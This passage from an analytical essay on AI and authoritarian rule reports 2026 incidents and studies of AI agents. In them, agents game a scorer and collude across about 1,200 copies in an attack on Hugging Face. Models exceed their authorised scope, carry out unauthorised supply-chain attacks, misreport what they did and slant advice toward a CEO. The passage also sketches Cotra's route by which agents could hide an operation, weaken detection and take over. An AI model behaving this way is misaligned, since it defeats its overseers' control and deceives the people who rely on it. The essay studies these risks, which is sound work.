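The best evidence that AI can exceed its authority comes from tests of AI agents in 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI.

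In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve hidden data as proof. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Because of a mistake, many of these agents had impossible tasks, and they began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they had found a way to produce the correct answer to any task. But they assumed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answer, so they worked together to fool it. As far as the investigators know, the scorer made no such check. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn more about how the scorer worked.

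The agents were well organised. One of them handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, directly or through others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the rest. Agents joined the attack even though they acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that it was outside their assigned tasks.

None of this was an attempt to seize power. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter summary with the same title, reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. When the agents experimented with falsifying their own records, they were trying to fool the scorer.

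The three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse the material. They covered only the agents' behaviour around the attack, leaving out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and a breach of the company's own systems that continued after 13 July.

Still, the incident weakens one proposal for keeping a regime's AI loyal. Finnveden and colleagues suggested that a ruler could ask many slightly different copies of a model and follow the majority. That works if the copies make independent mistakes, but not if they cooperate against the rules. Most of the activity in July came from a single internal OpenAI model, whose copies helped one another cheat.

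### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes exceeded its authority without asking for further instructions. It also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor, and in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done.

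Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was better at finishing difficult tasks and that OpenAI had reduced "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. But the model was also more likely to carry on without permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it was difficult to build an agent that pushes through obstacles but stays within its limits. A government would face the same problem, because it would want an agent that persists against a rival's defences but still obeys the law.

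The evidence on whether newer models are more obedient is mixed. OpenAI claimed that GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at staying within its authorised scope. But in simulated hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), GPT-6 Astra carried out more unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

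In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even after the testers told it that targets not on their list were off limits. AISI had not used OpenAI's normal safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The higher figure could also partly reflect greater skill, since a weaker model may try the same attack and fail. But the results make it hard to argue that obedience reliably improves with ability.

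Unlike the Leipzig militiamen, who refused to work, these models did more than they had permission to do. An automated police force with this fault might treat legal limits as obstacles to breaking up a protest, so a ruler's loss of control would not necessarily protect anyone from him.

### From failed tests to a lost state

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) explains how such failures could eventually cause governments to lose power. Agents might first set up a hidden operation inside an AI company, using the company's computers without permission. They could bring newer models into the operation and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more work to AI, the agents could gain control of its future models. If governments and armies had come to depend on those models, the agents might then be able to take military power.

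Cotra was one of the investigators, but this is her personal view. She wrote in August that agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months, and that the July incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She was judging, rather than measuring, how quickly the behaviour is getting worse. The later steps also depend on nobody discovering the operation in time to shut it down.

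So far, people have been able to keep AI under control. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI deactivated an unreleased model that played a key role in the attack. In September, after another agent got past its network restrictions, the company stopped the affected training run and paused similar work. No government has lost power to an AI, and dangerous behaviour in tests is weak evidence that one soon will, because the tests exist partly to find such behaviour.

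However, a company that is still testing a model can shut it down much more easily than a government that relies on it. OpenAI could give up a product launch, but a ruler who shut down an automated army might leave himself defenceless, perhaps in the middle of a war. People's ability to stop today's systems is therefore reassuring only as long as they can do without those systems.

### Repression needs less capable AI

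Many kinds of repression don't need AI that could escape anyone's control. In the Spotmedia interview, Harari says Iran uses face recognition to enforce its hijab law. The software doesn't have to plan anything to identify a woman on camera driving without a hijab, and the authorities may then confiscate her car.

Harari calls the idea of a single computer taking over the world "extremely unlikely". He is more afraid of surveillance empires run by millions of AIs. These could watch far more people than the secret police of communist Romania, which by his count had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers.

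If engineers learned to make powerful AI reliably obedient, the danger from rulers would grow. A method that keeps an AI agent within set limits would work for whoever has the authority to set them, including a dictator. Developers could instead train AI to refuse illegal orders, but a ruler who controlled the training could remove that safeguard. Fear of losing control may currently be one of the few reasons for a dictator not to hand his army to machines, and better safety research could remove that fear.

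### Where this view conflicts with the first

The first view assumes that somebody can make an AI workforce obey a ruler, while the fourth denies that anyone could do this reliably with the most capable systems. The two views can't both be true of the same system at the same time. A ruler who loses control of the AI doesn't have hegemony, even if his people are no freer than before.

But both could be true of AI at different levels of ability:

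| Level of AI | Could a ruler control it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching and message reading (exists) | Usually, despite errors | More repression, with people still carrying it out |
| Agents like those in the 2026 tests (exists) | Not reliably | Useful help with hacking and office work, and some attacks that nobody ordered |
| AI that can replace officials and soldiers (does not exist) | Disputed | Rule without other people's cooperation, or loss of control |
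| AI that surpasses people at almost everything (does not exist) | No, on the fourth view | Power passes from the ruler to the AI |

The disagreement is mostly about the third level. If an army of robots could work with AI that was still simple enough to control, a ruler could use the army to seize power, as the first view describes. He might later lose that power by building stronger AI, perhaps for fear that a rival state would do so first. The first view would then describe how he took power and the fourth how he lost it, and his people would be no better off in either period.

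If control fails before AI can replace soldiers, the ruler may never replace them. Visible failures could persuade him to keep human troops, but hidden ones might not. In the experiments on secret loyalties, people trained the hidden aim into the model. An AI that had developed its own aims could look just as loyal, and a ruler who trusted it would be in the position Harari describes.

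## Can AI replace officials, police and soldiers?

A ruler who distrusts his subordinates can use AI to watch them or to replace them. Watching them is technically much easier, and some governments have done it for years. But a ruler who only watches his subordinates still depends on them.

### Watching officials

China's Zero Trust system shows how much a government can learn about its own staff with fairly old software. The Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. Chen (2019), in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off*, reported that the system mapped officials' relationships from government databases. If an official's savings rose unusually fast, or a relative bid for a government contract, it estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if the estimate passed a set level.

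Zero Trust had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or a minor punishment. Over the same years, the party and the state disciplined an estimated 1.4 million people, so the system accounted for about 0.6 percent of the cases while covering about 1 percent of the country's administrative area. The comparison is rough, because the 30 counties and cities that used the system were relatively poor and remote and may have had fewer officials than average. Still, it gives no sign that the software caught many more people than ordinary inspectors would have.

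The project had started in such places to avoid resistance from powerful bureaucrats, but it met resistance anyway. A disciplinary official in Xiushui county told Chen that nobody in government wanted to hand over data, though they usually gave in under a bit of pressure. Others asked what law allowed a computer to search sensitive databases. By 2019 two counties and a city in Hunan province had switched the system off. The local governments did not explain why. The claim that it made officials uncomfortable comes from people who worked on it.

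Zero Trust also needed disciplinary officials to spend many hours labelling suspicious patterns in the data to train it. It explained its conclusions poorly, so the officials had to check its results before acting.

The central government kept pursuing the idea. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) describes a newer campaign that uses tools such as DeepSeek's models. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained an administrator of state assets in January 2025, after AI flagged possible misconduct in the bidding for several public projects. They found that he had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan in bribes.

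Methods that catch thieves can also find officials who resist a ruler for good reasons. The political scientist Maria Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians can't see exactly what they think or do. They can delay an order, leak it or quietly refuse to cooperate. But states now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records that were kept in separate systems. An illiberal leader can then identify and punish large numbers of officials he considers disloyal. Nagawa draws on cases from democracies and authoritarian regimes, and she wants new legal protection for officials.

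Her argument seems strongest for leaks. Software that compares who opened a document with who phoned a journalist could narrow hundreds of suspects to two or three. Delay is harder to judge, because an official who takes three weeks over a form may be disloyal or just busy, and punishing busy officials would make others resentful.

Surveillance helps least against people who refuse openly. Commanders in Leipzig in 1989 could see that half the militiamen in some companies had not come, but they had nobody to replace them. Surveillance might have stopped the militiamen from encouraging one another beforehand, but once they had stayed at home, only replacements could have solved the problem.

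### Plans to replace officials

The United Arab Emirates plans to move half of federal operations to AI agents within two years, one of the boldest plans of its kind. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making". The government will judge ministers partly by how quickly they adopt the agents.

The results so far are much more modest. The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026) describes four agents that the government launched in May 2026:

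- The procurement agent supports the teams that buy goods and services.
- The tax agent helps to verify and review data for audits.
- The customer service agent finds information for the human staff who answer the public.
- The technical agent manages IT services and helps technicians to fix faults.

Only the technical agent clearly does some of the work itself. The government also plans to train 80,000 employees, from ministers to junior staff, to use AI agents, which suggests it expects to keep most of them. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister who chairs the project's national committee, said agentic AI "does not replace people", according to Zawya's *UAE's new government work model to deploy Agentic AI in public services*. His ministry plans to convert 75 percent of its operations to agentic AI, though.

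The government was still signing up suppliers in late November 2026. The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026) reports on the first group. The Arabic-language newspaper Emarat Al Youm lists Microsoft, Google Cloud and Oracle among them, and quotes Sheikh Hamdan, the crown prince of Dubai, as saying that the aim is to move from testing AI to using it in daily government work. Most of the work therefore lies ahead, though this doesn't mean the plan has failed, because the deadline is not until 2028.

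It will also be hard to tell whether the plan has succeeded. A ministry with a hundred services could have AI draft the letters for fifty of them and claim to have met the target without cutting any staff. Ministers whose careers depend on the figure have a reason to count services like these. Better measures would be how many cases the AI decides without anyone checking, and how many staff the ministry could lose before its services stopped.

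The plan is also mostly about office work. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* lists the first-phase categories as services for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Even complete success in these services would not show that AI could command police or soldiers, although the tax agent could make it easier to audit a ruler's opponents.

In April 2025 Maksut Shadaev, Russia's minister for digital development, made a similar but less detailed claim that AI could replace half of the country's officials, and perhaps slightly more. *AI can replace half of Russia's civil servants* (2025), an article from the state broadcaster RT, reports this as an estimate of what AI could do and gives no evidence that any official has lost a job to it.

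RT itself may have gone further. Its head, Margarita Simonyan, has said that some of its presenters do not exist. She likes that they need no salary and that nobody can arrest them or search their homes. They also can't protest on air the way Marina Ovsyannikova did when she ran onto a Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign soon after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

If Simonyan's account is right, AI has taken over jobs whose holders could have refused to read a script. But Ovsyannikova was an editor at a different channel, so a synthetic presenter would not have kept her out of the studio. RT still needs people to choose the stories and run the broadcasts, and they could still interrupt a programme.

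### The same question in the United States

American agencies already use a lot of AI. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* cites a government inventory from April 2026 that lists 3,611 uses, about half of them running or in trials. Agencies class 445 as high-impact, meaning they can shape decisions with legal or material consequences. The Justice Department reports 114 of these and the Department of Homeland Security 55. The inventory does not count any jobs that AI has replaced, and an official may still make the decisions that the software shapes.

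An elected president would gain from replacing officials with AI for much the same reason as a dictator. *It’s Time to Worry About DOGE’s AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025), about the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, points out that a president's orders often have no real effect until civil servants change what they do. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (Institute for Law & AI) warns that AI could act as a "cognitive proxy" for the president, applying his preferences at every level of the executive branch.

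Suppose a president orders immigration officials to read an asylum rule as strictly as possible. Thousands of officials will interpret the order differently, and some will ask a lawyer whether it is legal. An AI system could apply the strictest reading to every case that same afternoon. It could apply a court's correction just as quickly, if the people who controlled its instructions obeyed the court.

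Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) expect future AGI to automate many of the decisions that now depend on officials' judgment. They think this could lead to a despotic state, but they also warn that private groups with AGI could become so powerful that the state loses its authority. A government that gains power over its officials by automating their work may therefore still be weaker than its AI suppliers.

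### Seeing is not enforcing

Police and soldiers are harder to replace than office staff because much of their work is physical. Lian calls this authoritarian AI's "last-mile problem" in his October 2026 essay. A ruler can learn far more from AI than from any secret police, but he still needs enforcers who will obey him. Lian also expects the costs to autocrats to rise in unexpected ways.

Even if AI identifies dissidents, a regime needs many officers to arrest them. The more accurate of the two dissent detectors described earlier gave the police about 9,750 names in a country with 50 million adults. Suppose each arrest takes four officers half a day. To arrest everyone on the list in one day, before they could warn each other, the regime would need 19,500 officers. With the less accurate detector's 504,700 names, it would need about a million. Better software can shorten the list, but it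 does not make each arrest easier. Any of those officers might also find a neighbour on the list.

Lian's argument is weaker when punishment does not need force. A government can use software to cancel a passport, freeze a bank account or, as in Henan in 2022, turn a health code red, without sending anyone to the person's door. But if someone with a red code walks through the gate anyway, somebody has to stop them, so these punishments work far less well once a crowd has stopped complying.

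### Drones and police robots

*Democracy Dies in Data Centers* lists automated violence among the ways AI could help regimes suppress dissent. Today's machines can do part of this. Drones can kill, but Amodei notes that most of those used in Ukraine are not fully autonomous. Police mostly use robots to inspect dangerous places or handle suspected bombs, usually with an officer controlling them.

The table separates the tasks involved in using force. Its ratings are rough judgments about machines in 2026, not measurements.

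| Task | Can machines do it? | People who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a wanted person | Often, with errors | Engineers who run the system |
| Choose whom to arrest or attack | Yes, if the ruler accepts its mistakes | Commanders, if they keep control |
| Kill or injure someone | Yes, usually under human control | Operators and launch crews |
| Restrain someone and take them away | Not reliably | Police officers |
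| Guard prisoners for months | Only in part | Prison guards |
| Load, recharge and repair the machines | Mostly not | Technicians and suppliers |

Killing is therefore easier to automate than arresting, so machines might make a massacre possible well before they could run a police state. This matters because a government spends far more time on ordinary policing than on massacres. A ruler with armed drones and no police could attack a crowd but could not hold its leaders for questioning or keep a city running afterwards.

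Partial automation could still make a ruler much safer. If one operator could supervise 100 drones and one technician could maintain 20, a force of 10,000 drones would need 100 operators and 500 technicians. It would need 10,000 operators if each drone required its own. A ruler could probably find 600 loyal people more easily than he could rely on the 8,000 men who assembled in Leipzig.

These numbers are invented, and such a force would also need factories, fuel, spare parts and communications. Its operators and technicians would each have more power, like the engineers Gunitsky and Schneier call digital praetorians. But 600 people are easier to pay well and watch closely. An elected leader could also more easily staff such a force with his own supporters, so the danger exists even if some soldiers are still human.

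### Whether AI favours its boss

Replacing an official with AI helps a ruler only if the AI serves him and not the law. *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) tested a mild form of this problem by examining whether AI models give advice that favours the person they report to, even when nobody has told them to.

They invented a company whose chief executive (CEO) would get a $250,000 bonus if its operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the company was on course to beat the target by $40,000, and in others to miss it by $30,000. The model had to recommend how much to spend on a research programme or a marketing campaign. Cutting either would raise this year's income, by enough to earn the CEO the bonus when the company was on course to miss the target, but could cost the company money later.

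An experiment by So and Imas included 5,757 successful trials with eight AI models from different companies. Two sentences in the model's instructions told it whether it reported to the CEO, the board or an outside auditor, who also received its recommendation about an investment. The evidence stayed the same, and every model was told to be objective and consider long-term value.

They measured the cut as a share of the budget, then compared trials where the bonus was at risk with trials where it was safe.

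| The model reported to | Increase in the recommended cut when the bonus was at risk |
|---|---|
| The CEO | 8.1 percentage points |
| The board | 3.5 percentage points |
| An outside auditor | 4.3 percentage points |

Some of the increase may be a reasonable response to a company falling short of its target, since it appears even when the model reports to an auditor. For this reason, So and Imas subtract the auditor's figure from the CEO's, which leaves 3.8 points, or $2,850 of the $75,000 research budget. This gap falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.065 on a one-sided test). The 4.2-point gap between the CEO and the other two groups combined meets that standard (p = 0.027).

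Two controls support this explanation. The models showed no detectable shift when the decision was about equipment, which did not affect the income that counted towards the bonus. In a follow-up with four models that all reported to the CEO, the increase was 12.2 points when the bonus went to the CEO but only 4.2 when it went to another executive. This suggests the models responded to whose bonus it was, not just to the missed target.

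The results varied widely between models. Five of the eight recommended clearly larger cuts when the CEO's bonus was at risk, while OpenAI's o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku did not. Although So and Imas call all eight frontier models, several were small or old when the trials ran in April 2026. The researchers also chose the models partly because they expected them to differ, so "five of eight" is not an estimate of the share of AI models in general that would behave this way.

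In a further experiment, So and Imas told models exactly how much future value the company would lose by cutting research. The gap between models that reported to the CEO and those that reported to the auditor grew to 7.8 points, but mainly because the auditor's models became more cautious. That figure excludes DeepSeek R1, which So and Imas dropped after it showed a large effect in the opposite direction. With it included, the gap was 4.2 points.

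Changing the instructions helped, but how much depended on the wording. Asking a model to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference. Asking it to identify conflicts of interest reduced the response to the CEO's bonus by about a quarter across four models, but that estimate is too uncertain to show a real improvement. Telling a model that the bonus was a conflict and must not influence its recommendation reduced the response from 9.7 points to 1.9. Changes to the models may have affected the comparison, because So and Imas collected some of these results months apart.

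This is weak evidence about unlawful orders. Cutting a research budget is legal and may be justified, and nobody in the experiment ordered the model to break a law or hurt anyone. A model that shifts a budget by a few thousand dollars might still refuse to draw up a list of journalists to arrest, while one that never favours its boss might carry out a direct order it ought to refuse. The study also has no human comparison, so it can't show whether a CEO's human adviser would have been more objective.

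It is better evidence about ordinary office work, where a minister may get the advice that helps him without having to ask for it. The most effective fix also depends on who writes the AI's instructions. A board could tell its AI to ignore the CEO's bonus, but a ruler could tell his AI to protect his position, or have it trained from the start to be loyal only to him.

### What would settle the question

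The most useful figure would be the smallest human staff that has kept a security service running. The Stasi's eighteen officers and about 600 informers in Perleberg give a baseline. If a service covered a similar district with two officers and no informers, and could still make arrests, that would be strong evidence that AI can replace security staff. The count would have to include contractors, prison guards, repair crews and any foreign engineers who maintained the software.

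Such a service would need to work during a crisis as well as in normal times. It might run well for a year and then fail when 70,000 people filled the streets or its technicians stopped work. A government could test how much the service depends on its technicians by sending them home for a month and recording what broke, but it would have little reason to publish the results.

Researchers could adapt So and Imas's experiment to test obedience. They could give current models the work of a police analyst, vary whether the models report to a minister or a court, and give them orders that are more and more clearly illegal. The results would show when each model refuses, and whether changing two sentences in its instructions is enough to make it refuse earlier or later.

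## Does AI surveillance prevent dissent?

Surveillance can prevent a protest by letting police find and stop the organisers beforehand, or by deterring people who expect the police to find them. AI could strengthen both effects. Most of the quantitative evidence comes from China and concerns face recognition, cameras and databases that are older than today's language models.

### Where the chain can break

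Suppose a factory has not paid its workers for three months, and one of them messages her colleagues to propose a march on the town hall. To prevent the march, the state first has to collect her message or film her talking to people at the gate. It has to identify her and predict that this complaint will lead to a march, although most complaints don't. Then somebody has to punish her, or at least visit her. Finally, her colleagues have to hear about it and decide that marching isn't worth the risk.

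AI helps most with the first three steps. According to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, Chinese internet companies used to employ thousands of people to catch what simple filters missed. For example, users complained about censorship by writing "river crab", which in Chinese sounds like the official euphemism "harmonisation", and only a human moderator would understand the pun. Newer models can recognise sarcasm, transcribe voice messages and read upside-down text in pictures. Software from Watrix recognises people by their walk from up to 50 metres away, with a reported accuracy above 90 percent, so wearing a mask may not prevent identification.

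The worker could still avoid all this by proposing the march in the canteen. Prediction is also unreliable. Organisers are so rare that even a fairly accurate detector flags far more innocent people than organisers. Punishment usually requires police officers, although Iran's system can fine women for going without a headscarf and block their bank accounts without direct police involvement.

The last step depends on what people believe, and surveillance can change those beliefs in ways that deter dissent or encourage it. Nandong's *State surveillance and collective dissent* models a government that doesn't know how people feel and has to decide whether to repress them. People expect a better-informed government to repress more, so surveillance can frighten them. But surveillance can also stimulate dissent when people have access to public information, because they can then coordinate. For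 instance, if everyone at a factory learns that the police visited one worker about her wages, they might all realise how many of them are angry.

### Face recognition and the weather

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the main quantitative study, Beraja, Kao and colleagues searched nearly three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from 7,837 face-recognition companies. They found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. One police department in Heilongjiang province wanted a system that covered at least 30 million people. To measure unrest, they used 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020 from a database compiled from news reports.

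Police buy face recognition in response to unrest, so simply comparing places that have more of it with places that have less might make the technology look as if it caused protests. When unrest in a prefecture (an area between a province and a county in size) rose by one standard deviation, security agencies' purchases of face recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter.

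To get around this, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which the police can't control. They used a statistical program to find which combinations of 18 weather measures best predicted unrest. Weather predicted little on its own, but it helped predict unrest on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. One of the best predictors was thunder on such a day. They didn't have to know why, but they mention several possible reasons, such as storms causing hardship or making it harder for the police to mobilise.

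They then found that the same kind of weather led to less unrest where security agencies had already bought more face recognition. If the weather would normally lead to four extra incidents in a prefecture, it would lead to about three in a prefecture with one standard deviation more face recognition.

| What the prefecture had more of | Reduction in the effect of weather that favours unrest |
|---|---|
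| Face recognition bought by security agencies | About a quarter |
| That face recognition together with high-resolution cameras | Half or more |
| High-resolution cameras alone | No effective reduction |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | About 5 percent, too uncertain to count |

The last row helps to rule out the explanation that well-run prefectures buy more technology and also have less unrest. If that were the whole story, face recognition in hospitals should also go with less unrest. Past unrest didn't explain the result either, and the estimate barely changed when Beraja and colleagues accounted for earlier police hiring.

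But only the weather was close to random. Security agencies chose how much face recognition to buy, and those that bought a lot may also have recruited more informers or trained their officers better, which would not show up in hiring figures. The basic estimate is also fairly imprecise. It is statistically significant only at the loose 10 percent level, although it reaches the usual 5 percent level after adjusting for differences in population.

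In average weather, prefectures with more face recognition had almost the same amount of unrest as those with less. The difference appeared when the weather favoured unrest, so the technology seems to have damped flare-ups more than it lowered everyday discontent. By the study's averages, only a quarter of the events counted as unrest were protests. The rest were demands and threats, such as a threat to boycott something, though Beraja and colleagues found similar results for each type.

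Beraja and colleagues counted unrest from news reports, so police could make a place look calmer than it was by pressuring local journalists. The researchers reply that China's censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest. They also warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

A year after a department bought face recognition, it was hiring fewer officers, and a larger share of the new ones worked at desks. This change in recruitment doesn't show that machines could replace a department's officers altogether.

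### More surveillance, more arrests

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, argues that surveillance would lead a government to arrest more people rather than fewer. A ruler who can't tell his committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to keep everybody content, for example with clinics and pensions. Once he can identify the committed opponents, he can save money by arresting them and spending less on everyone else.

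Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a Chinese police surveillance programme that began in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist for petitioning the authorities booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop them. This phase used little of what people now call AI. The second phase added street cameras, and later face recognition, starting with a pilot in 660 of about 3,000 counties and districts.

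The police introduced the system in some places before others, so Xu could compare how the two groups changed over time. After the first phase, counties with a completed system increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than the rest. The range comes from two methods that tend to err in opposite directions. The figures leave out most of the cost of the surveillance system, which the central government paid for.

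After the second phase, each pilot county detained about 0.1 more political prisoners a year than other counties. That is one extra prisoner per county every ten years, but the average was only 0.13 a year, so Xu describes the number as almost doubling. The prisoner counts come from a US congressional commission's database, which has gaps. Xu reduces this problem by comparing each county with itself over time, but the estimate would still be biased if activists found it easier to document arrests in places with cameras.

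Welfare spending also grew more slowly in counties with the first-phase system, and the pilot counties ended up with about 2.4 percent fewer hospital beds than Xu would have expected without the system. On this evidence, digital surveillance replaced some of the benefits a regime uses to buy support, but it increased physical repression. Xu also suggests that arresting people early could help a government avoid violent crackdowns later, though this can't be tested with the data on prisoners and budgets.

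Xu also did not measure protest. By 2017 the pilot counties were detaining no more people than the others. Perhaps the police had already arrested most of the dissidents, or the dissidents had learned to hide. The arrest figures look the same in both cases, although the first would be a success for the regime and the second a failure.

Xu found that security spending rose, while Beraja and colleagues found that police hiring fell. Both findings can be true, since they concern different years and different technology, and security budgets cover much besides new recruits.

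### Later evidence from China

Newer work mostly supports the idea that cameras have little effect without software. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, compares the locations of 136,330 protests in China with those of surveillance cameras found in 8.2 million street-view images. Cities with more face recognition had fewer protests, especially where cameras were dense. Cameras alone made no reliable difference to a city's total number of protests. They did suppress protest within about 200 metres in the most heavily monitored places, but there were signs that some of it moved a few streets away.

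That is a much larger set of protests than Beraja and colleagues had, and the findings are consistent with theirs. But the city-level result is an association, and cities with face recognition may differ from other cities in ways that also affect protest.

The fear that surveillance creates may wear off. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *Does Digital Surveillance Boost Citizen Compliance?*, studied two pilot surveillance projects in China that happened to coincide with national social surveys. People complied significantly more when surveillance was new, but the effect faded as they got used to it and reconsidered how likely they were to be punished. Strengthening the surveillance didn't bring back the initial surge. But this was everyday compliance, and someone who ignores a camera when crossing the road may still fear it at a march.

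Digital surveillance may also do less damage to a regime's public standing than informers do. *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance* (Xu, 2020) describes a survey experiment with over 500 students at two Chinese universities. Both kinds of surveillance deterred civic participation, because people feared that the state would single them out. But digital surveillance was less likely to reduce people's trust in each other or their view of the regime's legitimacy, since no agent intrudes on anyone's private life. If that holds outside universities, a modern police state could avoid some of the lasting distrust that the Stasi left.

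This advantage may depend on people not thinking about the surveillance very much. *Knowing Is Disturbing* combined another survey experiment in China with 50 interviews. People who read revealing information about digital control supported it significantly less, and surveillance put them off more than censorship did. A ruler therefore has to tell people about surveillance to frighten them, even though telling them makes him less popular.

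Dissent in China does not seem to be disappearing. Carrozza and colleagues note that the China Dissent Monitor has recorded a continuing rise in incidents even as surveillance has grown. They point out that unpaid wages and demolished homes still make people angry when censors delete the complaints. The rise is consistent with the studies above, because people may have more to protest about while face recognition keeps the increase smaller than it would have been. The monitor may also have become better at finding protests. Still, its count is evidence against the claim that AI has already made protest impossible in China.

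Carrozza and colleagues also stress that the Communist Party relies on neighbourhood committees, local officials and community police stations as well as software. All of these were in place long before the cameras, so it is hard to credit the technology with everything they do.

### Xinjiang in one week

In Xinjiang, police used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform to detain people on a scale that studies of other provinces don't capture. The platform flagged people, and officials decided what to do with them. Human Rights Watch first reported on the platform in February 2018.

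*China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), a leaked document, reports that from 19 to 25 June 2017 the IJOP surveillance platform sent local governments in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for the re-education camps, and criminally detained another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that 2,096 were put under preventive surveillance and 5,508 cases apparently remained open.

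The Irish Times writes that the authorities thought almost everyone on the list should be detained or interned. The bulletin's figures put the share at 67 percent, which is lower but still very high for one week. The Chinese government called the leaked documents "pure fabrication and fake news", according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists.

The breakdown by prefecture suggests that local officials mattered a great deal. In Hotan they detained or interned about 92 percent of the people flagged. In Kizilsu, which the document calls Kezhou, they did so with about 32 percent. Perhaps the platform flagged more serious suspects in Hotan, or perhaps officials in Kizilsu were more cautious or slower. Either way, a flag did not lead automatically to a camp. (The four prefectures' totals add up to 24,612, so at least one number is wrong, but an error of 200 is too small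 to explain the difference.)

Nothing in the bulletin suggests that most of the 15,683 had planned a protest. A state willing to intern two-thirds of the people on such a list can suppress dissent without predicting it well, because it removes so many people and frightens their neighbours. The software would have had much less effect without the camps, which might have worked about as well with a cruder list.

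### Cameras in Russia, Belarus and Turkey

Russia is an example of a government whose claims about AI exceed what it has installed. On 27 July 2026 Alexander Bastrykin, the head of Russia's Investigative Committee, said that biometric software had helped his investigators identify hundreds of suspects from video footage. The Insider reports that the committee also uses AI to look for people involved in "extremist" activity. But Bastrykin's total is not limited to extremism cases, and he has an obvious reason to publicize the system's success.

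Russia has made more progress at identifying people than at predicting what they will do. By May 2026 only about 7 percent of its 15 million cameras, or roughly a million, were connected to AI. That is enough to cover city centres but leaves out most of the country. The FSB, Russia's domestic security service, also commissioned a system called Pauk ("spider"), which was supposed to read the news, identify opposition figures and forecast protests. The contractor couldn't make it work, and duty officers kept writing their daily summaries with the tools they already had.

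The case of the Russian pensioner who wrote "No to War" on buildings shows the limits of surveillance that can identify protesters but not predict what they will do. The footage did not prevent the protest, and an officer with time to watch the recordings might have recognised the pensioner without AI. The punishment may have discouraged others who heard of it, but their number can't be inferred from a conviction.

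Belarus has made this kind of delayed punishment more systematic. The Insider reports that the security services used software to search footage of marches in 2020 and 2021, sometimes identifying people whose faces were blurred or partly covered. Some went to prison years after marching. In Turkey, after protests over the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, police compared street footage with social media profiles and detained about 2,000 protesters and independent journalists.

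In both countries the protests took place first. The technology could still make the next one smaller, because people can no longer assume they are safe once they get home. That is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require figures on later protests.

### Venezuela's existing system and the planned one

In a September 2026 report, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, warns that Venezuela could become one of the first countries outside China to adopt China's newest AI surveillance. ProBox, an organisation whose director contributed to the report, summarises it in the Global Voices article *Warning Signals* (2026).

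Most existing surveillance technology is not advanced AI. Over two decades, Venezuela bought cameras, networks, databases and command centres from Chinese companies such as Huawei and ZTE. The Homeland Card, a digital ID linked to social benefits, had 21.8 million registered users in January 2023, about three-quarters of the population. The state can compare these records with biometric and welfare data, although ASPI's researchers describe the overall system as fragmented and technically limited. In January 2025, the government opened a command centre that then-president Nicolás Maduro said ran on Chinese technology and AI.

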